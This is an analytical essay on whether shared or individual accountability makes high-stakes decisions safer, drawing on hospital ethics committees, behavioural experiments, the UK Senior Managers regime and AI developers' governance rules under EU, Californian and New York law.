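In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court treated shared responsibility as an advantage. It allowed the parents of Karen Quinlan, a young woman who had permanently lost consciousness, to have her ventilator removed, and gave her doctors immunity if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she would not recover. The court took the idea of a committee from an article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician, and said its most appealing feature was "the diffusion of professional responsibility for decision". A doctor who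 fears being sued may keep treating a patient even when nobody thinks it is right, and sharing the decision can remove that fear.

Mark Siegler, a physician at the University of Chicago, saw this danger and subtitled his 1986 essay on ethics committees "Decisions by Bureaucracy". Dougherty (1995), in *Clinical Ethics*, cites Siegler for the worry that consultation encourages doctors to abdicate their responsibility. A patient trusts a doctor partly because the doctor has a personal duty to that patient. That duty means less if the doctor can pass hard decisions to a group that will never see the patient again.

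A year later, Bernard Lo warned about committees that agree too easily. The psychologist Irving Janis called this *groupthink*, and it is more likely when a committee meets in private, where no patient or relative can object. It could happen even among conscientious people. The Seattle committee's chairman never called a vote until he was sure that everyone agreed, so a member with doubts had to either drop them or hold up the whole group.

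The usual reply to Siegler is that consulting a committee is optional, the committee only gives advice, and the treating doctor remains responsible. Most committees do seem to work this way. The Catholic Health Association's *Today's Ethics Committees Face Varied Issues* describes a survey in which only 6% of the 315 respondents said their committee made decisions. Nearly all the rest described committees that gave advice, with or without recommendations.

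This reply is right about who has formal responsibility but less convincing about how people behave. Dougherty concedes that a doctor who rejects a committee's advice will probably need strong reasons. But a doctor who accepts it needs none, and can cite the committee if things go badly. So can a chief executive who follows a safety group's recommendation. Advice best preserves the decision-maker's responsibility when they have to explain accepting it as fully as they would explain rejecting it.

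The reply to Lo is that committees can learn better habits. Dougherty suggests they had learned to negotiate without conformism, but his evidence is indirect. Committees kept spreading and the literature grew more confident, though committees that suffered from groupthink could have spread just as quickly. His advice on records is more useful. Some committees kept no records, partly to stop courts from using them, but the prevailing view was that a committee should enter its advice and reasons in the patient's chart.

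### Mice, charities and groups of eight

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they share a decision. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech gave 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Participants learned only afterwards that the laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice, which were healthy but unsuited to research.

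Of these participants, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Anyone who chose the money received €10, and if at least one person chose it, all eight of the group's mice died. The money was taken by 46.0% of those deciding alone and 58.6% of those in groups. All of the groups' mice died.

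A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give the charity €15, and a group's combined donation of €120 went ahead only if all eight members gave up their €10. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the €10, compared with 58.3% of the 120 in groups. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly changed among those deciding alone.

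Falk and colleagues also had the members of 30 groups choose one at a time, telling each what the earlier ones had done. Overall, 72.1% of members kept the money. Once one person in a group had kept it, nearly everyone after them did too, and only two groups made their donation.

The explanation is that people deciding in a group are less likely to be *pivotal*, meaning that their own choice changes the outcome. Suppose someone would pay €40 to save the eight mice. If the decision is theirs alone, they should refuse the €10. If they think there is a 10% chance that all seven others will refuse, their own refusal is worth €4 to them (10% of €40), so they take the money, even though they care about the mice as much as before. As this predicts, participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money.

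This design resembles a race between AI companies more than a vote on a committee. Any one of eight developers can release a dangerous model, the one that does so earns money, and the other seven achieve nothing by holding back. Marginal risk analysis can follow the same logic. It may describe the risk correctly, but eight companies that all reason this way could cause harm that none of them would have chosen alone.

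### When voting makes no difference

Experiments with majority votes have given different results. Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (*Voting and (im)moral behavior*, 2022) ran three experiments with 1,983 people and found no evidence that voting made participants more selfish.

In the first experiment, 574 Swedish students chose between about $7.50 for themselves and measles vaccine for children. Some decided alone, and others voted in groups of 49. Of those deciding alone, 21.1% chose the money, compared with 21.4% of those voting. In the second, 704 people recruited online could take money from four charities, individually or by majority vote in groups of five. On average, they chose to take it in 51% of cases when deciding alone and 44% when voting. In the third, 705 people each proposed an amount to take, and the group took the middle proposal. Voting again made no significant difference.

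One likely reason for the contrast with the mice is how people earned the money. In Falk and colleagues' groups, a person who chose the €10 got it regardless of what the others did, but refusing it saved the mice only if everyone else refused too. In a majority vote, both the money and the donation depend on the group's decision. Let *p* be the chance that one person's choice decides the group's outcome, *b* the personal gain and *h* the value the person puts on avoiding the harm. In the mouse groups, taking the money is worthwhile if *b* > *ph*, so a small *p* favours selfishness. In a majority vote, the condition is *pb* > *ph*, and the *p* cancels out, so the person faces the same choice as when deciding alone.

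An older experiment suggests that this account is incomplete. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006) used a *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. In one version, two people made the decision together, and the selfish division went ahead only if both chose it. The *p* cancels out here too, yet people chose less generously than when they decided alone. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) offers the explanation that neither chooser can be singled out for blame.

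Hansson and colleagues' studies were much larger and closer to a committee vote, so they deserve more weight on that question. Replications of the dictator game have mostly tested a different finding. Larson and Capra (2009), for example, confirmed that many people avoided learning how their choice affected someone else when they could, and then behaved less fairly. This is a concern with lone officers too, because one person can also avoid reading an unwelcome test result.

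For a safety committee, it therefore matters which rewards depend on the group's decision and which depend on a member's own vote. If all the members own shares that will rise after a launch, they have a conflict of interest, but voting together doesn't make it worse. By contrast, a member who votes "no" faces the consequences of annoying the chief executive even if the model is released anyway.

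### How often one "no" matters

In a committee of five that decides by majority, one member's vote decides the outcome only if the other four split two against two. If each of those four approves a release with probability 0.8, independently of the others, there are six ways for them to split evenly, and the chance of that happening is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 15%.

The chance depends on the rule and on how keen the others are:

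| How often one person's "no" changes the outcome | Others approve with probability 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 6% | 41% | 81% |
| Two required approvals | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| One officer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for safety because it covers the case in which one person has noticed a problem and nearly everyone else is ready to launch. That person has almost no power to stop the launch under a majority vote, but can usually stop it with a veto. When the others are already doubtful, a veto adds little, because somebody else will probably use theirs. The drawback of vetoes is that the company holds up more safe models by mistake.

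Now suppose that opposing a release costs the fifth member 10 units of trouble with colleagues, and that she values stopping it at 40. With the others at 0.8, her "no" in a majority vote is worth about 6 (15% of 40), so she keeps quiet. Three changes could make her speak:

- *A veto for each member* raises the value of her "no" to about 16 (41% of 40), which is more than the trouble it causes.
- *A recorded vote* leaves her influence at 15%, but protects her reputation if the model later does harm. If that protection is worth 5 to her, her "no" is worth about 11 in total.
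- *A written dissent* gives a higher body her reasons. If the board stops one in five of the releases that go ahead over her objection, her chance of preventing a release rises from 15% to about 32%, and her "no" is worth nearly 13.

Each of these measures can backfire. A recorded vote lets the chief executive see who objected, and if this raises the penalty for objecting from 10 to 15, the member will stay silent after all. The record helps most if its readers include people who can't punish her, such as independent directors. A written dissent achieves little if nobody above the committee reads it. Members with vetoes may each wait for somebody else to do the unpleasant job of using one, as witnesses to an emergency sometimes do. The dictator game with two choosers suggests this risk is real, because either player alone could have prevented the selfish division.

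The Seattle committee had none of these arrangements. It voted only after everyone agreed, and its members were anonymous, so an outsider could not have known who argued for the accountant.

### Duty, repetition and discussion

People in these experiments had no professional duty to the mice or the children. A doctor or safety officer has training, colleagues who expect certain standards, and sometimes legal duties that attach to a named person. Some people also refuse to do harm even when refusing seems pointless. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of the group members who were certain their choice wouldn't change the outcome still turned down the money. A company could try to appoint such people, though an executive who wants quick approvals has a reason not to.

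Meeting repeatedly could help or hurt a committee. In the charity experiment, groups became more selfish in the second round, after members had learned that their donation had failed. A safety committee whose objections never change anything might likewise give up. But the participants were anonymous and met only twice, whereas the Seattle committee met every two weeks for four years. In that time, members can earn a reputation for good judgment, and a committee that sees one objection prevent a disaster may take the next one more seriously.

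The biggest omission is probably discussion, because a member who explains her objection can change her colleagues' votes. In the majority vote above, the model has a 97% chance of release if she votes "yes" and 82% if she votes "no" without saying why. If her reasons lower each colleague's chance of approving from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance of release falls to 31%.

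## Bank managers and AI developers under rules that name who is responsible

British banks can make decisions in committee, but a named manager must still answer for each important part of the business. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* has required this since March 2016, and it later expanded to cover insurers and most other financial firms. AI developers can mostly choose whether to name a responsible officer, so banks offer some of the best evidence on what happens when the law requires one.

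### Why Parliament wanted names

Few senior bankers faced consequences for the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that they had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", and that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes both remarks to explain why the regime exists. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets.

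Both excuses are hard to disprove after the event, so the rules make firms settle in advance who is responsible for what:

- *Senior managers* hold certain listed posts, such as chief executive, head of finance, or chair of the board's risk committee. A regulator has to approve each of them.
- Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, a document setting out the duties that person answers for. The firm also draws a map showing how everyone's duties fit together.
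- The firm must give some responsibilities to somebody, including its culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers.
- Below the senior managers, the firm itself certifies every year that staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

The *duty of responsibility* makes these documents matter in law. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had first wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

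Suppose a bank committee approves a new type of loan that turns out to break the rules on lending to people who can't repay. The head of lending sits on the committee, and her statement of responsibilities covers consumer loans. If she noticed that the tests left out people with irregular incomes and insisted on new tests, she may have a good defence. If she voted for the loan because everyone else did, the committee's agreement won't protect her. The head of marketing also voted for the loan but doesn't answer for lending under this duty.

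All six members share the decision, but one of them has a strong personal reason to check it. This could counter the effect in the mouse and charity experiments, where people behaved worse when their own choice seemed unlikely to matter. It could also lead the other five to check less carefully, because they know that member's career is at risk.

Even when the whole board is responsible for a matter, the regulators want one person to take the lead. Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* gives the example of a firm's culture. The board is collectively responsible for it, but the chair must lead the board in developing it. The PRA regards collective and individual accountability as complementary, and most of the people it consulted agreed.

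A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers senior managers whose very poor decisions cause a bank to fail. It applies to managers who make such a decision, agree to it or don't try to prevent it, so having been only one vote among many is not a defence in itself.

### The manager who reassured the board

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. A supplier in the same banking group ran the system. TSB's two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly. Its *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600, which fell to £81,620 because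 he settled early.

TSB's board had approved the move, but Abarca was responsible for the relationship with the supplier. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the PRA criticised him for the assurance he gave the board. He hadn't checked it well enough, so he answered for the information behind a collective decision.

AI developers could learn from this, because a committee that approves a model also relies on what other people tell it. If the head of testing assures the committee that the filters work, a rule like Britain's would hold that person responsible for the assurance and the executive in charge of the release responsible for the release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mainly cover who makes the final decision. They are much less useful when the decision was reasonable but the evidence was wrong, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters.

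The fairness of singling out Abarca is harder to judge. He was the only individual the regulators publicly fined over the failure, although many people had worked on the project and the directors could have asked harder questions. But he had accepted a post with defined duties, and the PRA didn't punish him merely because the system broke down.

### Did the banks behave better?

The PRA's evaluation found that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms believed the regime had improved behaviour. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Firms mentioned clearer board responsibilities and better handovers between managers.

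These are opinions that firms gave to their own regulator. The PRA acknowledged the difficulty and advised caution. A manager who thinks the rules are useless has little reason to tell the people who enforce them, and surveying more firms wouldn't change that. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. That is a smaller problem, because a random sample of 120 firms would put the true figure within about four percentage points of the survey's result.

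The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were judging other people and weren't answering a regulator. But the mix of firms surveyed changed over the period, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Memories of the crisis and stricter rules on bonuses could also have contributed to the rise. Banks cut the bonuses of people responsible for serious failures, but the PRA couldn't show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent.

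Punishment has been rare. The FCA opened 34 investigations in nearly five years and took action in one (Sheen, *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*). Later figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) show that between the start of 2022 and October 2024 the FCA opened 24 cases against senior managers, took action in two and closed 28 with no action. The FCA's chief executive has said that only about a third of cases should close with no action. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, mostly over conduct that predated the regime. According to Linklaters, Abarca's penalty was the first in Britain for breaking the conduct rules specific to senior managers. It came seven years after those rules began.

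In the best-known case, which did not involve a committee, the FCA fined Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts, City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports. He had approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

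A regime can work with few penalties if managers take more care because their names are on a document. The PRA mainly uses the regime for bank managers this way. When its supervisors find a problem, they ask the firm which senior manager will fix it. Being named seems a more plausible source of any improvement than the fines, since a manager who looked at the record would conclude that a penalty was very unlikely. An investigation can still harm a manager, because it may last for years and hold up a career even if the regulator drops it.

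### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

After consulting in 2025, the UK government announced plans in April 2026 to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to remove annual certification and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the law. The regulators could then write simpler rules of their own. For some senior posts, a firm would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval.

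The proposals UK regulators published on 22 October retreat less from individual accountability than they seem to. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that senior managers would keep the duty of responsibility and their conduct rules even where the firm only had to notify the regulator. The FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year but admits that regulators would have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that unsuitable people might get through.

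Approval in advance may have been a weak filter. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications, and it had never formally rejected one. Firms withdrew 98, probably in some cases because they expected a refusal, so the filter stopped more applications than the absence of rejections suggests.

None of the larger changes was law at the start of December 2026. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) had passed from the House of Lords to the Commons. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and hope to introduce the new rules in the second half of 2027.

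Both sides seem to accept that the core of the regime is worth keeping but that the paperwork is excessive. Firms complained about having to update a statement whenever a manager's reporting line changed, and about thousands of yearly checks on junior staff. An AI company could avoid nearly all of this paperwork by writing statements for perhaps ten people.

AI also makes the regime harder to apply. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a July report on AI in retail finance. The review found that when an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, it may be clear which manager is accountable, but that manager will find it hard to control the system or show that they took reasonable steps. Developers face the same difficulty with their own agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, a named OpenAI executive could have been clearly responsible for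 the model and still have had no practical way to follow what hundreds of agents were doing.

### Answering for the process or the result

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that expecting to explain themselves improves people's judgment only under some kinds of accountability. People think more carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached the judgment than about the result.

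Other conditions can make judgment worse. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it instead of thinking the question through, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to look for reasons it was right. A safety officer who reports to a chief executive with a launch date knows what the chief executive wants. Officers who approve a risk report before outside reviewers see it, as normally happens at Anthropic, already have a decision to defend.

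People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had participants choose a product to support, told them that it had done badly, and asked how much more to spend on it. Participants who expected to be judged on their decision process put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the results. Someone judged on results has a reason to keep trying to rescue a bad choice, and a developer that has spent a fortune training a model may be tempted to do the same.

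A later study supports outcome accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both kept some of each benefit.

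Feedback probably explains the difference. The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, so they could improve. A safety officer makes only a few major decisions a year, and a release that causes no disaster may have been safe or lucky, so judging the officer by results alone would mostly reward luck.

A developer could still use outcomes to judge smaller predictions. Before a launch, the officer might give a 20% chance that outside testers will find a general way round the filters within 30 days. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The officer scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the testers find no such method and 0.64 (0.8²) if they do. One score reveals little, but fifty would show whether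 the officer was habitually too confident.

British law combines the two approaches. The duty of responsibility applies only after a breach, but the manager's liability depends on the steps they took. This is fair in principle, although people judge the same steps more harshly when they know that things went wrong. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants who read about medical decisions rated them as worse when the patient did badly, even though the doctor had known the same things beforehand. Reasons written down before a release would help, because a reviewer could assess them without being told the result.

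Studies of auditors have tested a simpler measure, publishing the responsible person's name, with mixed results. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audit quality improved and fees rose after Britain began requiring the lead partner on a company's audit to sign the report personally. When the United States later required firms to disclose the partner's name in a separate form, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement. Signing a report may affect partners more than being named on a form, or the American audits may have had less room to improve.

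### Defensive decisions and scapegoats

A *defensive decision* protects the person who makes it but is worse for the people it is meant to serve. In a 2005 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Of the doctors, 93% reported practising defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests that patients didn't need. In 2019 Florian Artinger and colleagues reported a survey of 950 managers in a public administration, who described about a quarter of their most important decisions as defensive. Both studies rely on self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate how often they act defensively.

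It would be easy to conclude that personal penalties make safety officers too cautious, but they could also leave an officer much too bold. Suppose an officer personally gains 1 unit from a launch, in pay and goodwill, and loses 50 if the model visibly causes harm. She comes out ahead as long as she thinks the chance of harm is below 2% (1 ÷ 50). Now suppose the launch is worth 100 units to society:

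- If the possible harm would cost society 500, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 20% (100 ÷ 500). An officer who refuses above 2% is too cautious.
- If the possible harm is an epidemic that would cost 1,000,000, launching is worthwhile only at a risk below 0.01%. An officer who accepts up to 2% will take a risk 200 times too high.

Heavier penalties would make the first problem worse, and they can't solve the second, since nobody can lose more than their career, money and freedom. A rule about process can do better because it can require more evidence when more lives are at stake.

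Personal liability can also deter good candidates. Several firms told the UK government that it discouraged people from abroad, particularly Americans, from applying. An AI company would recruit from a far smaller group, because very few people can judge whether a test of a model's biological knowledge was hard enough.

Compliance officers, who check that a company follows the law, sometimes fear they will take the blame for executives who ignored them. They often cite Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money transfer company. The company forfeited $100 million in 2012 after fraudsters used its outlets to cheat customers. The US Treasury then sought $1 million from Haider, and in 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work for money transmitters.

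Haider accepted responsibility for some of the failures, including not cutting off outlets that his staff had reason to suspect. There is little good evidence on how often companies make scapegoats of compliance officers, and individual cases seldom settle who was at fault. But the risk of scapegoating is greatest when an officer has responsibility without power. An officer who can be blamed for a release should be able to stop it, or at least take an objection to the board. By that standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a reasonable position, because the post includes approving releases. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is at greater risk, because it isn't clear that the Director can block a release the Chief AI Officer wants.

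### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The European Union has the most detailed rules on how an AI developer should divide these jobs. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. It describes four responsibilities and, for each, an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it at a large developer |
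|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces serious risks | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking this work, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
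| Assurance | Establishing whether the company's methods are adequate, and informing the overseers | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

So under the code, a developer has both a committee and responsible individuals. The people who want to launch have to manage the danger they create, so they can't treat safety as someone else's job. Another executive, who has no product to ship, checks their work, and a committee oversees both. Under the code, the company should also give all of them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company, like a hospital, can weaken reviewers by withholding these resources, even if their formal powers stay the same.

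The code doesn't give the release decision to any one of these people, though, and it doesn't require a developer to publish their names. The executive who checks the risks may also report to a chief executive who wants to launch, so separating the two jobs reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code gives companies that sign it an accepted way to show that they meet their legal duties, while other companies have to show this by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers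 have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into line. The company pays the fines, so an executive who neglects these duties risks much less than a British bank manager does.

### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets AI developers choose who is responsible. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of safety tasks, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to release a model. The company can meet both requirements with an officer, a committee or several of each, and it doesn't have to name anybody. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

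New York came closer to the British approach. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made each large developer "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to require internal governance practices instead of designated people.

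The dropped phrase would have been a modest requirement, because "senior personnel" could mean a whole group and the company would still have paid any fine. But a regulator investigating an accident would have known whom to question first. Companies could also have met the requirement easily, since they should know who is responsible for compliance even if no law makes them say so.

Illinois relies more on audits. Its SB 315 will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can find that a company didn't follow its own procedure, no matter who was in charge of it. But audits work better when responsibilities are clear, because the auditor can ask a particular person for the evidence.

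### OpenAI and Meta on paper

OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, assigns responsibility to companies and names no individual who is responsible for a release. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company in the group, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board of directors oversees the most serious risks.

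The board of a subsidiary is a committee with legal duties, which gives European regulators somebody to hold to account. But it may have little influence over a model that engineers in California design, train and test. How much its oversight matters depends on whether it can delay a European launch that the parent company wants, and the framework does not say whether it can. The framework refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for more on who decides, so the chief executive keeps the same authority and the Safety Advisory Group remains advisory.

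OpenAI is more specific about changes to the document. The Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the head of security and several other executives can propose them, and the legal department oversees the process. The company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is a weaker requirement than approval. It then has 30 days to publish the changes and the reasons for them.

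The main weakness is in the part on accepting risk, where OpenAI doesn't identify who gives the approval. A model "may be approved" for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels. OpenAI promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In a British bank, somebody's statement of responsibilities would have to cover this approval.

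The published framework only summarises what OpenAI prepares for the EU, so the full version may assign the code's four responsibilities to particular people. If it does, OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 complicates the assignment, because the company put research and safety under one executive, and the code's standard arrangement needs at least one executive who monitors risk and doesn't run research. OpenAI could give the monitoring job to somebody else, such as its chief compliance officer, or persuade regulators that another arrangement works as well.

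Meta's framework is clearer about who is responsible, even though the company refused to sign the EU code. A regulator could find the two responsible executives within minutes. British statements of responsibilities would also require Meta to settle whether the Director can approve a release alone. Meta would have to decide this before a release, when neither executive yet has a reason to claim that the decision belonged to the other.
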